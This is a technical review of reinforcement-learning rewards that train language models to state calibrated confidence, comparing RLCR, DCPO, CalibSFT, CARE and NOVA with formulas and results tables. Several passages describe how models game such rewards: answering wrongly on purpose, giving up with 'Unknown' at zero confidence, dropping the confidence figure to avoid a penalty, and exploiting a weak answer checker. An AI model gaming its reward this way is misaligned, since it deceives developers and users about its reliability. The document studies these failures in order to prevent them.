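The last condition keeps the model from gaining reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The slope of the honest value is $V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)$, so greater accuracy increases this value wherever a right answer receives more reward than a wrong one. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, and a designer only has to check it there. For the weighted squared error, $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, which again gives $k\le1$.

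The schemes that Tan and colleagues tested are below. The setting $a$ is any positive number.

| Reward | Right answer, $f(q)$ | Wrong answer, $g(q)$ | Safe from gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | $1$ | $0$ | Yes, but ignores confidence |
| Squared error alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | No |
| Log loss alone | $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | No |
| Correctness and log loss | $1+k\ln q$ | $k\ln(1-q)$ | No |
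| Correctness and squared error | $1-k(1-q)^2$ | $-kq^2$ | Only if $k\le1$ |
| Brier-log hybrid | $q$ | $q+\ln(1-q)$ | Yes |
| Overconfidence-$a$ | $\frac{(a+1)\ln(1+aq)-aq}{(a+1)\ln(a+1)-a}$ | $\frac{\ln(1+aq)-aq}{(a+1)\ln(a+1)-a}$ | Yes |
| Underconfidence-$a$ | $\frac{aq+\ln(1-\frac{aq}{1+a})}{a-\ln(1+a)}$ | $\frac{aq+(a+1)\ln(1-\frac{aq}{1+a})}{a-\ln(1+a)}$ | Yes |

Log loss with a correctness bonus is safe in practice if the model cannot state a confidence too close to zero. Tan and colleagues convert each whole number $n$ from 0 to 100 into $(n+0.5)/101$, so the lowest possible confidence is 1/202. With that floor and a log-loss weight of about 0.19, the model cannot game the reward.

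### A reward built from users' thresholds

The same family of rewards follows from asking what a confidence number is for. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, gaining $1-t$ if it is right and losing $t$ if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile exactly when the answer's chance of being right exceeds $t$. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, twice the average payoff from a right answer is

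$$2\int_0^q(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2$$

and from a wrong one it is

$$-2\int_0^q t\,dt=-q^2$$

These are the two parts of the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward by averaging over thresholds in this way.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their weaker conditions comes from some weighting of the thresholds, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. The weighting determines where accurate confidence matters most. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also tries a weighting that favours thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a reward resembling log loss. The fixed amounts determine how strongly the reward encourages the model to attempt difficult questions.

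Several designs widen that fixed gap. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for retrieved documents, gives each answered question a reward of $2y-1-\lambda(q-y)^2$. Halving this reward and adding a half gives $R_k$ with $k=\lambda/2$, so the safe limit among answered questions is $\lambda=2$. Xuan and colleagues go further for search agents, using a margin that keeps the reward for every right answer above the reward for any wrong one.

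### From tolerating overconfidence to tolerating underconfidence

Safe rewards differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Squared error penalizes a stated confidence that is 30 points too high as much as one that is 30 points too low. Tan and colleagues order the other safe rewards around it, from an overconfident end, where too much confidence is penalized less than too little, to an underconfident end, where it is penalized more. The accuracy-only reward is the limiting case at the overconfident end, and the Brier-log hybrid is the limiting case at the underconfident end.

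The table has three columns of figures calculated from their formulas. The first is the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success. The other two are the expected loss from stating a 90% or 30% chance of success when the true chance is 60%.

| Reward | Honest attempt at 10% | Stating 90% for 60% | Stating 30% for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
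| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| RLCR ($k=1$) | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.007 | 0.171 | 0.089 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.076 |

The penalty for overconfidence grows down the table, while the incentive to attempt a hard question nearly vanishes. Tan and colleagues' experiments broadly follow this pattern: across three small models, rewards nearer the underconfident end generally produced less overconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed on easier mathematics problems but fell on DeepMath-103K, a harder set. On the easiest third of DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B reached 53% with the accuracy-only reward, 51% with the RLCR reward and 33% with the hybrid reward.

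The likely reason is that the starting model was overconfident, but its low-confidence answers were wrong more often than its high-confidence ones. A heavy penalty for overconfidence favours the low-confidence answers, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from. Qwen2.5-3B's Brier score and ECE generally stopped improving at about Overconfidence-4, so stronger penalties did little more to improve calibration.

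### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is that the checker marks answers accurately. According to the theorems, the model earns the most reward by stating its chance of being marked right, which can differ from its chance of being right if the checker makes mistakes. If the model is right 80% of the time, and the checker rejects one right answer in ten and accepts one wrong answer in twenty, the best confidence to state is 73%. Errors that a model can exploit are worse. If the checker only looked for the reference answer in the text, RLCR would give the full reward of 1 to a reply that named all three judges' states with 100% confidence.

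The theorems also describe the best possible policy, which training may not find. RLCR doesn't discourage attempts when the model's confidence is calibrated, but it usually isn't at the start of training. With $k=1$ and any stated confidence $q$, the expected reward is $q(2p-q)$. A model that always states 90% therefore loses reward on average when it attempts questions on which its chance of being correct is below 45%. It could avoid this loss by stating a lower confidence or by giving up, and it may learn to give up first.

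A model may rarely try stating a lower confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses before training. They prove that the training signal for any confidence value shrinks with the probability of sampling it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between stating 90% and stating 30%. If it states 30% only once in a hundred responses, the training signal towards 30% is 25 times weaker than if it used both equally often. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved between a few numbers it used often.

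Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that when a model writes its confidence as text, randomness in the number adds its variance to the expected squared error. For example, a model that states 50% half the time and 90% half the time for the same answer averages 70%. Even if 70% is correct, the variation adds 0.04 to the expected squared error for each answer. Always writing the same number for the same reasoning would remove this added error, but Fan and colleagues point out that redesigning the reward cannot.

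Accuracy and calibration can also conflict during training, even when one policy is best for both. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right. Reinforcing the right responses raises the model's average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. The proof concerns the direction of each training step, so it does not contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem about the policy training should end with.

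The choice of algorithm also matters because the theorems concern expected reward. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the quantity that training maximises. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both omit this division, and Tan and colleagues do so specifically to avoid a known bias in confidence.

Finally, the theorems cover only a single answer that is either right or wrong, not partial credit or long answers with several claims. They also don't establish what a model should do when its documents lack the answer. Tan and colleagues ask whether it should reply "not enough information" at 100% confidence or offer a guess near 0%. That depends on how the developer scores the first reply, so the developer has to set the scoring rule before training.

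### Choosing a reward

The squared error with $k$ no greater than 1 is a sensible default. It is bounded and penalises overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and $k$ alone controls the balance between calibration and effort. To choose $k$, a developer can sample several answers to each training question and estimate how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds at least half the time on most questions, $k=1$ gives the strongest safe pressure towards calibration. If many questions have success rates of 10% or 20%, a smaller value such as $k=1/3$ preserves the model's incentive to try.

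In theory, a smaller $k$ also looks better than moving far towards the overconfident end of Tan and colleagues' spectrum. With $k=1/3$, an honest attempt at 10% has an expected reward of 0.07, and each of the two errors in the table lowers the expected reward by 0.03. Overconfidence-1000 does worse on all three measures. But Tan and colleagues tested only $k=1$ and $k=2$, so finding the best weight below 1 will take trial runs.

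A heavier penalty for overconfidence makes sense when a confident error would do serious harm. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98 under RLCR and 3.6 under the Brier-log hybrid. The loss of accuracy on DeepMath-103K is a reason to try the hybrid only on questions the model already answers fairly well. The hybrid and the log-loss rewards also need limits on the stated confidence, since a wrong answer at exactly 100% would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

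The safety check has to cover every part of the reward, not just the confidence formula. If the program skips the penalty when it finds no confidence number, the model can gain 0.81 on a wrong answer by omitting its 90% confidence. Tan and colleagues prevent this by treating a missing number as the worst possible confidence, which is 0% for a right answer and 100% for a wrong one. The check also has to cover any bonus for declining to answer. With $k=1$, a bonus of 0.25 makes declining the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

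## What goes wrong during training and how it shows

A training run can fail even as its calibration metrics improve. The clearest case is when the calibration penalty is too large and the model learns to give up on questions it could have answered.

### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested this with HotpotQA, in which each question comes with ten passages, two of them relevant. They removed two passages from every question. A third of the questions lost only irrelevant passages (easy), a third lost one relevant passage (medium), and a third lost both (hard), which left the model to answer from memory. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B for 500 steps with each reward. The middle columns give accuracy, while ECE and AUROC cover all questions together.

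| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RLCR with squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.97 |

RLCR reduced accuracy very little. Doubling the squared-error penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was selectively giving wrong answers. With log loss added, the model answered almost none of the hard questions correctly. By the end of training, it was answering some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0, though not every time. On one question, it did so in six of eight samples.

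ECE and AUROC don't reveal this problem, and both are best for the least useful model. An answer of "Unknown" at 0% confidence is always wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated, which improves ECE. It is also easy to rank below a real attempt, which improves AUROC. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which equals the average RLCR reward, does reveal the problem. It was 0.21 for RLCR, 0.17 with the squared error doubled and 0.05 with log loss.

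The damage varied by dataset. On DeepMath-103K, where the accuracy-only model was right 42% of the time, both unsafe rewards drove accuracy to nearly zero. On HotpotQA with all its passages, where the accuracy-only model was right 66% of the time, the same rewards lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. This roughly fits the theory of rewards that models can game, under which a model gets more reward by giving up when its chance of success is below 50% with the doubled squared error, or below about 65% with log loss.

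But an unsafe reward does not always lower accuracy. On the hardest third of BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 32% with both the accuracy-only reward and the doubled squared error. Gemma 4 E2B lost no accuracy on HotpotQA when Tan and colleagues added log loss. A successful trial on one model therefore doesn't show that an unsafe reward is harmless.

The remedy is a safe reward. Log loss with the small weight and confidence floor described earlier also worked in practice. Accuracy on the hard HotpotQA questions was 20.9%, almost the same as with the accuracy-only reward. It is best to stop a failing run early, because once every sample in a group is "Unknown" with 0% confidence, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal for recovery.

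### When calibration costs accuracy

A safe reward can also reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes this to a conflict between two gradients, the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to improve accuracy and calibration. Let $y$ be the outcome of a response, $\varphi$ its confidence and $c$ the model's average confidence on the question. If a loss $\ell$ compares $c$ with the model's accuracy, the overlap between the two directions is

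$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(y,\varphi)$$

If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, the derivative and the covariance are both positive. The overlap is then negative, so the two goals conflict.

This proof is weaker than it looks because it treats accuracy as a fixed target. The formula leaves out that a rise in accuracy also narrows the gap for an overconfident model. RLCR also scores each response separately. If a model states 90% confidence for everything, the squared error penalizes wrong answers far more than right ones, which pushes the model towards right answers. The penalty works against accuracy only when it is larger for right answers than for wrong ones, for example 0.16 for a right answer at 60% confidence and 0.04 for a wrong one at 20%.

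The paper's remedy is decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which rewards the two parts of a response separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training adjusts the text before the marker only for correctness and the text after it only for calibration. The confidence reward is

$$R_c=-\left|\,q-\tfrac12(\bar y+y)\right|$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the group's answers that are right. If two of eight answers are right, the target is 62.5% for those two and 12.5% for the other six. The group's share makes the target less noisy, and the individual outcome teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

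On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. ECE was similar, at 0.128 and 0.139. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. Using only the group's share as the target kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised ECE to 0.209. Using only individual outcomes gave an accuracy of 58.7% and an ECE of 0.138.

The accuracy-only model averaged 60.4% when it gave answers alone and 57.4% when the prompt also asked for confidence. RLCR's apparent loss is about four points against the first figure and one point against the second. Estimates of the loss also differ between studies. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the two rewards on three models, and Wang and colleagues used the same model and training data as the DCPO study. The test questions differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

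| Study | Model | Accuracy-only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.0% | 41.7% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from seven points to none, so combining the two goals does not always cause one. Measuring it in a given system requires an accuracy-only run with the same model, data and number of steps. If that run is clearly more accurate, separate rewards are worth trying. Lee and Lee instead ask the model for a second confidence figure, for its reasoning. They penalise the model if this figure is high when the answer is wrong, or if it differs from the answer's confidence when the answer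 is right. This brought their Llama model's accuracy back to 56.7%.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers to a question are right, but the model cannot tell which. Its confidence target is 62.5% when the answer is right and 12.5% when it is wrong. The reward is based on absolute error, which is smallest at the median target, so the best confidence to state is 12.5%, half the true chance of being right. If three quarters of the answers are right, the best confidence to state is 87.5%.

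The paper's theorem on optimal confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward DCPO uses. Squared error would fix this, because it is smallest at the mean of the targets, which is 25% here. Wang and colleagues prove that a mixed target of this kind is safe with any strictly proper rule. DCPO's good results suggest that the distortion was small in practice, perhaps because its models could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

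### How GRPO's normalisation distorts confidence

Under RLCR, standard GRPO's division by the group's spread can give a wrong answer a large positive advantage. Consider four wrong answers to one question:

| Stated confidence | Reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.315 | −1.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.145 | −0.51 |
| 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
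| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.455 | 1.59 |

With an accuracy-only reward, this group would have no effect. Under RLCR, the update depends on confidence alone. The model should learn to be less confident here, but the advantage of 1.59 applies to the whole response, so training also reinforces the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. When two of eight answers are right, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, which is only slightly higher. DCPO avoids this problem because its confidence reward does not affect the reasoning.

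Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. If four answers are all wrong, and three are given 90% confidence and the fourth 89%, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 with division and 0.013 without it.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give the general result. Suppose a group contains only two reward values, $r_H$ and $r_L$, and a share $\rho$ of the responses receive the higher one. The spread is

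$$\sigma=(r_H-r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

so the two advantages are

$$A_H=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_L=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The difference between the rewards cancels out, so a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer has the same effect as a penalty of 1. He and colleagues found that most groups in their training had only one or two reward values. Their models had to follow an accuracy target set by the user, but when the researchers restored the division, the models declined questions at nearly the same rate whatever the target.

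The same cancellation can cause overconfidence. Suppose every response in a group gives the same answer, half at 90% confidence and half at 60%, and that such answers are right 70% of the time. The 60% figure is closer to the truth. When the answer is right, 90% earns 0.15 more than 60%. When it is wrong, 90% earns 0.45 less. On average, 90% comes out behind:

$$0.7\times0.15-0.3\times0.45=-0.03$$

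Division turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% figure gets +1 in 70% of groups and −1 in the other 30%, for an average advantage of +0.4. Training pushes the model towards 90% because the division has removed the extra penalty for a confident error.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, which concerns predictions of uncertain outcomes. According to He and colleagues' summary, removing the division reduced both the bias in the advantages and the overconfidence. Confidence that drifts towards 0% and 100% during training is a likely sign of the problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports this pattern in its RLCR run but does not test whether the division caused it.

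The usual remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. He et al. cite two 2026 papers that defend the division because it can make training more stable or efficient. Without it, large penalties produce large updates. This matters little for RLCR, whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, but can destabilise training with a log-based reward. In tests by He et al., removing the division had no consistent effect on accuracy, so there is little reason to keep it when confidence is part of the reward.

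### Starting from too few confidence values

Even with a good reward and no division, a model can only learn from the confidence figures it gives, and untrained models rarely give low ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model gave few different figures for the same question throughout training.

As a result, the trained model's confidence fell too little on harder questions. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR still helped: AUROC did not improve in the training curves, but across eight sets of mathematics questions it rose from 0.72 before any training to 0.82 after RLCR. Starting with a narrow range of confidence seems to limit, but not prevent, the model's learning about its errors.

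The remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the success rate.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with the average of the success rate and the response's own outcome. If 30% of responses are right, right ones get 65% and wrong ones get 15%.
3. Choose equal numbers of examples for each confidence figure. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
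4. Train the model on the confidence in every example, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is right, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

Each cell below gives AUROC, then ECE, averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions or eight sets of general questions, which include HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.72, 0.34 | 0.66, 0.47 |
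| CalibSFT only | 0.80, 0.14 | 0.61, 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82, 0.14 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86, 0.09 | 0.71, 0.18 |

Fine-tuning alone matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics, the subject of the training data. On general questions, it lowered ECE but made the ranking of answers worse than before training. Combining fine-tuning with RLCR gave the best results on every measure and was about two points more accurate than RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE for the other four training methods that Wang and colleagues tried, including DCPO.

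The model's stated confidence can also get stuck at one wrong value during training. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. In one response, the model explained that its answer came directly from a source, then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues suspect the model mistook the 0–100 scale for a 0–10 scale.

RLCR would reinforce that mistake, because stating 10% earns more than stating 90% whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, and accuracy on these questions was about 42% even after training. This doesn't fully explain the problem, because one of the stuck runs used the accuracy-only reward. When Tan and colleagues restarted the runs from the same model, the problem mostly disappeared. A developer should therefore repeat a strange run before changing the reward, and compare the model's written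 explanation with its stated confidence.

### Errors in the correctness check

All these methods rely on a program to mark answers correctly. Tan and colleagues, for instance, accept a HotpotQA answer if its word-overlap score with the reference answer is above 0.7. "Second Battle of Bull Run" therefore passes when the correct answer is "First Battle of Bull Run", because four of the five words match, while "NYC" fails when the reference is "New York City". Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can carry over into the model's confidence.

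Because the model learns to state its chance of passing the check, its calibration will look perfect as long as the developer tests it with the same checker. The error shows up only when a person marks a sample of answers. If the errors are random and $a$ and $b$ are known, a developer can recover the true chance afterwards with

$$p=\frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

This correction fails if mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of questions, such as those with dates or abbreviations. It also fails if the model learns to exploit the checker, because $b$ then rises during training.

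GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes a checker's random mistakes more harmful on easy questions. If all eight answers in a group are right and state the same confidence, but the checker rejects one because of its wording, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. A wrong answer in a group of eight with two right answers gets only −0.58. The largest penalties therefore go to lone failures in groups of successes, where a checker's mistakes are especially likely to appear.

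It is better to repair the checker before training than to correct the confidence later. Tan and colleagues removed multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from DeepMath-103K because the questions and reference answers often used inconsistent formats. In later experiments, they also told the model to consider ambiguity in the grading when it stated its confidence. That may make the stated confidence match the checker's grades more closely, but it also makes it a less direct estimate of whether the answer is true.

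### What to log during training

A developer can catch most of these failures by recording the following at regular intervals, on the same held-out questions where possible:

- Accuracy at each level of difficulty, alongside an accuracy-only run. A loss concentrated on hard questions suggests that the model is giving up.
- The share of answers that decline the question, and the share with a confidence of exactly 0.
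- Accuracy minus the Brier score. If ECE improves while this figure falls, the model is becoming less useful.
- AUROC, and average confidence on right and wrong answers separately. If both averages fall together, the model has become more cautious without getting better at spotting its errors.
- The number of different confidence figures per question, and the share of answers at the most common one.
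- The share of groups in which every answer is wrong but the rewards differ. Confidence alone drives the updates from these groups.
- The share of responses with a missing or invalid confidence figure. In the DCPO study, this fell from 1.6% to 0.2% within 40 steps, so a persistent or rising share deserves attention.
- The training loss and the size of the gradient. When Tan and colleagues trained two Llama models on BigMath, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed under every reward they tried, with a spike in the loss. Saved copies of the model from before the spike limit the damage.
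- A few dozen marked answers, checked by hand, with extra attention to high-confidence answers that the checker rejected.

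## Training on fixed sets of retrieved documents

Joint training is simplest when each question comes with a fixed set of documents and the model only has to read them, answer and state its confidence. Because the model never searches, all its sampled answers to a question rest on the same evidence. In this setting, Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the RLCR reward, and Liu and colleagues used NOVA, which fine-tunes models on about 2,000 of the models' own best-calibrated responses.

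### RLCR with some of the evidence removed

Damani and colleagues turned HotpotQA, with its two needed paragraphs per question, into an exercise in judging evidence:

1. They kept both needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest.
2. They adjusted the number of irrelevant paragraphs so that every question had eight in total. The length of the input therefore gave no clue about what was missing.
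3. They marked an answer right only if it matched the reference answer exactly.
4. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B once through 20,000 such questions, sampling 32 responses to each. The reward was RLCR's, plus a reward for using the required format.

In this format, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of uncertainty, and a confidence from 0 to 1, each between its own tags. The prompt contains instructions to give specific doubts, including other approaches that might lead to a different answer, and not to suggest corrections.

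One test question asked for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*. The researchers had removed the two paragraphs needed to answer it, leaving eight that described French, Italian and American productions he had appeared in. The untrained model answered "Italian" with 80% confidence, and the model trained for accuracy alone answered "American". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence and noted that the text never gave his nationality. All three answers count as wrong under exact matching because the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French".

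The table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order. The full-evidence test used 1,000 questions with both needed paragraphs present, and the mixed-evidence test used 500 questions built the same way as the training set.

| Training | Full evidence | Mixed evidence | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 30.4%, 0.59, 0.59 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Accuracy-only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.54, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
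| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 44.4%, 0.08, 0.80 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

RLCR's best-known result, an ECE of 0.03, comes from the full-evidence test. The mixed-evidence test is closer to what a real retriever returns, and on it RLCR had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.54 for accuracy-only training. RLCR was slightly less accurate on both tests, but the differences are within the margin of error.

Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence across all answers. On the full-evidence test, a model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.24. The accuracy-only model scored 0.37 and RLCR scored 0.21, so only about 0.03 of the improvement reflects telling right answers from wrong ones. On the mixed-evidence test, the corresponding gain over constant confidence was twice as large, from 0.25 to 0.19. The model can detect a missing paragraph, which probably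 explains why RLCR ranked answers better when the evidence was worse.

The RLCR model's confidence figures were also more consistent across different answers. If a model gives several incompatible answers to one question over repeated attempts, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On other question sets they often exceeded 100%, but were still lower than the accuracy-only model's.

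Learning both skills together seems to have helped. Damani and colleagues also started from the finished accuracy-only model and trained only its analysis and confidence, using squared error. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

The written analysis improves calibration but lengthens responses. RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens on the full-evidence test, compared with 92 for the accuracy-only model. Telling the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis shortened its responses to 113 tokens but raised its ECE to 0.09.

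### How far the RLCR result extends

RLCR improved calibration less in other models. On the full-evidence test, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from a different developer, had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after accuracy-only training. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after accuracy-only training. A developer should therefore not expect an ECE of 0.03 from a new model. AUROC was 0.58 for both models after RLCR.

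The six other question sets cover trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and mathematics. None includes documents, so they test whether calibration carries over to answering from memory or by reasoning. They don't measure how well the model would perform with a different retriever, a company's internal files or much longer passages.

Their average also hides both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the accuracy-only model. If the RLCR model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61% respectively. It seems to have kept the moderate confidence that suited its training questions. The accuracy-only model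 was well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it was nearly certain of every answer and the questions were easy.

The marking rule affects measured accuracy even on HotpotQA. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested an RLCR model on 1,000 full-evidence questions, with a language model as the judge. The judge marked 86.1% of the model's answers correct, compared with 62.1% under exact matching in the original study. A model whose confidence averaged 62% would be 24 points underconfident by the judge's marking. A developer who trains with exact matching should therefore expect the model's confidence to be too low for users who would accept "French" for Sernas.

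Rodriguez and Rohrbach also ask how many answers a user could accept without checking. They rank the answers by confidence and find the largest share that can be accepted from the top while keeping errors within a limit. A user could accept 87.5% of the RLCR model's answers with a 10% limit, 34.7% with a 5% limit, and 2.4% with a 1% limit. The user could accept none of the accuracy-only model's answers at any of these limits. RLCR models tend to express confidence in a few round numbers, so a user cannot separate the safest answers from others with the same confidence.

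Their own method, CARE, raised the share at the 5% limit to 74.7%. It pools answers to different questions during training and finds the confidence threshold $\tau$ that would keep errors within a chosen limit. It then adds this reward, with $y$ for the outcome and $q$ for the stated confidence:

$$(2y-1)\,\text{sign}(q-\tau)\,(q-\tau)^2$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the reward for a right answer is +0.04 at 70% confidence and -0.04 at 30% confidence. The signs are reversed for a wrong answer. Additional rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values.

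The threshold reward is not a proper scoring rule. If the threshold stays fixed, the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right keeps rising as its stated confidence increases from the threshold to 100%. CARE's confidence scores are therefore better suited to ranking answers than to use as probabilities. After a correction fitted to 500 training questions, CARE's ECE on the HotpotQA test was 0.08, compared with 0.02 for RLCR.

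### NOVA's rules and training examples

RLCR leaves the model to discover how evidence should affect confidence. NOVA starts from the faults that Liu and colleagues had found in their tests with misleading and useless passages, and prescribes a response to each:

- If the passages contradict one another, the model should set them aside and answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them.
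- If some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as if they were absent.
- If no passage helps, it should again answer from memory.

To make examples of this behaviour, Liu and colleagues paired each of a set of HotpotQA training questions with a group of three passages. Some groups contained the correct passage and at least one that contradicted it, some contained the correct passage and unhelpful ones, and some had no useful evidence. Each model then wrote 16 responses per question, 96,000 in all. In each response, the model had to judge whether each passage could answer the question, judge whether the group pointed to a consistent answer, and apply the rules before answering and stating its confidence.

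Most of these responses did not survive the filters. The counts below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| All parts of the response are readable | 78,200 |
| The judgements of the passages are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning mentions the rules | 28,790 |
| Best-calibrated response to each question | 4,895 |
| Question survives for all four models | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of each kind of passage group | 1,945 |

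The check on the rules searches for words such as "rules" or "Step 4", so a response can pass while applying a rule badly. The check on passages is stricter and removes more than half of Llama's readable responses.

The researchers picked the best-calibrated response by comparing the Brier scores of individual responses, which does not optimise accuracy directly. Suppose 15 of the 16 responses to a question are right at 90% confidence and one is wrong at 5%. The right ones each have a Brier score of 0.01, and the wrong one has a score of 0.0025. If all 16 pass the other filters, NOVA keeps the wrong answer, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate it.

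Selecting responses by a single outcome also favours extreme confidence levels. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a squared error of 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong. Either response would have a larger error than a right answer given with 95% confidence. The fine-tuning stage that Wang and colleagues ran before RLCR partly avoids this bias because it averages each outcome with the success rate over many samples.

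The final step is supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Liu and colleagues ran it on four Nvidia L20 graphics cards. They did not use reinforcement learning or have a stronger model write the responses, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the misleading and useless passages.

### NOVA's results

For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same questions, answers and confidence figures, but without the reasoning in between. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC, averaged over the four models.

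| Test passages | Untrained | Answers and confidence only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, partly synthetic | 0.41, 0.66 | 0.41, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.73 |
| Five, partly synthetic | 0.28, 0.67 | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.73 |
| From a keyword retriever (BM25) | 0.46, 0.64 | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.32, 0.70 |
| From a neural retriever (Contriever) | 0.49, 0.63 | 0.51, 0.61 | 0.30, 0.71 |

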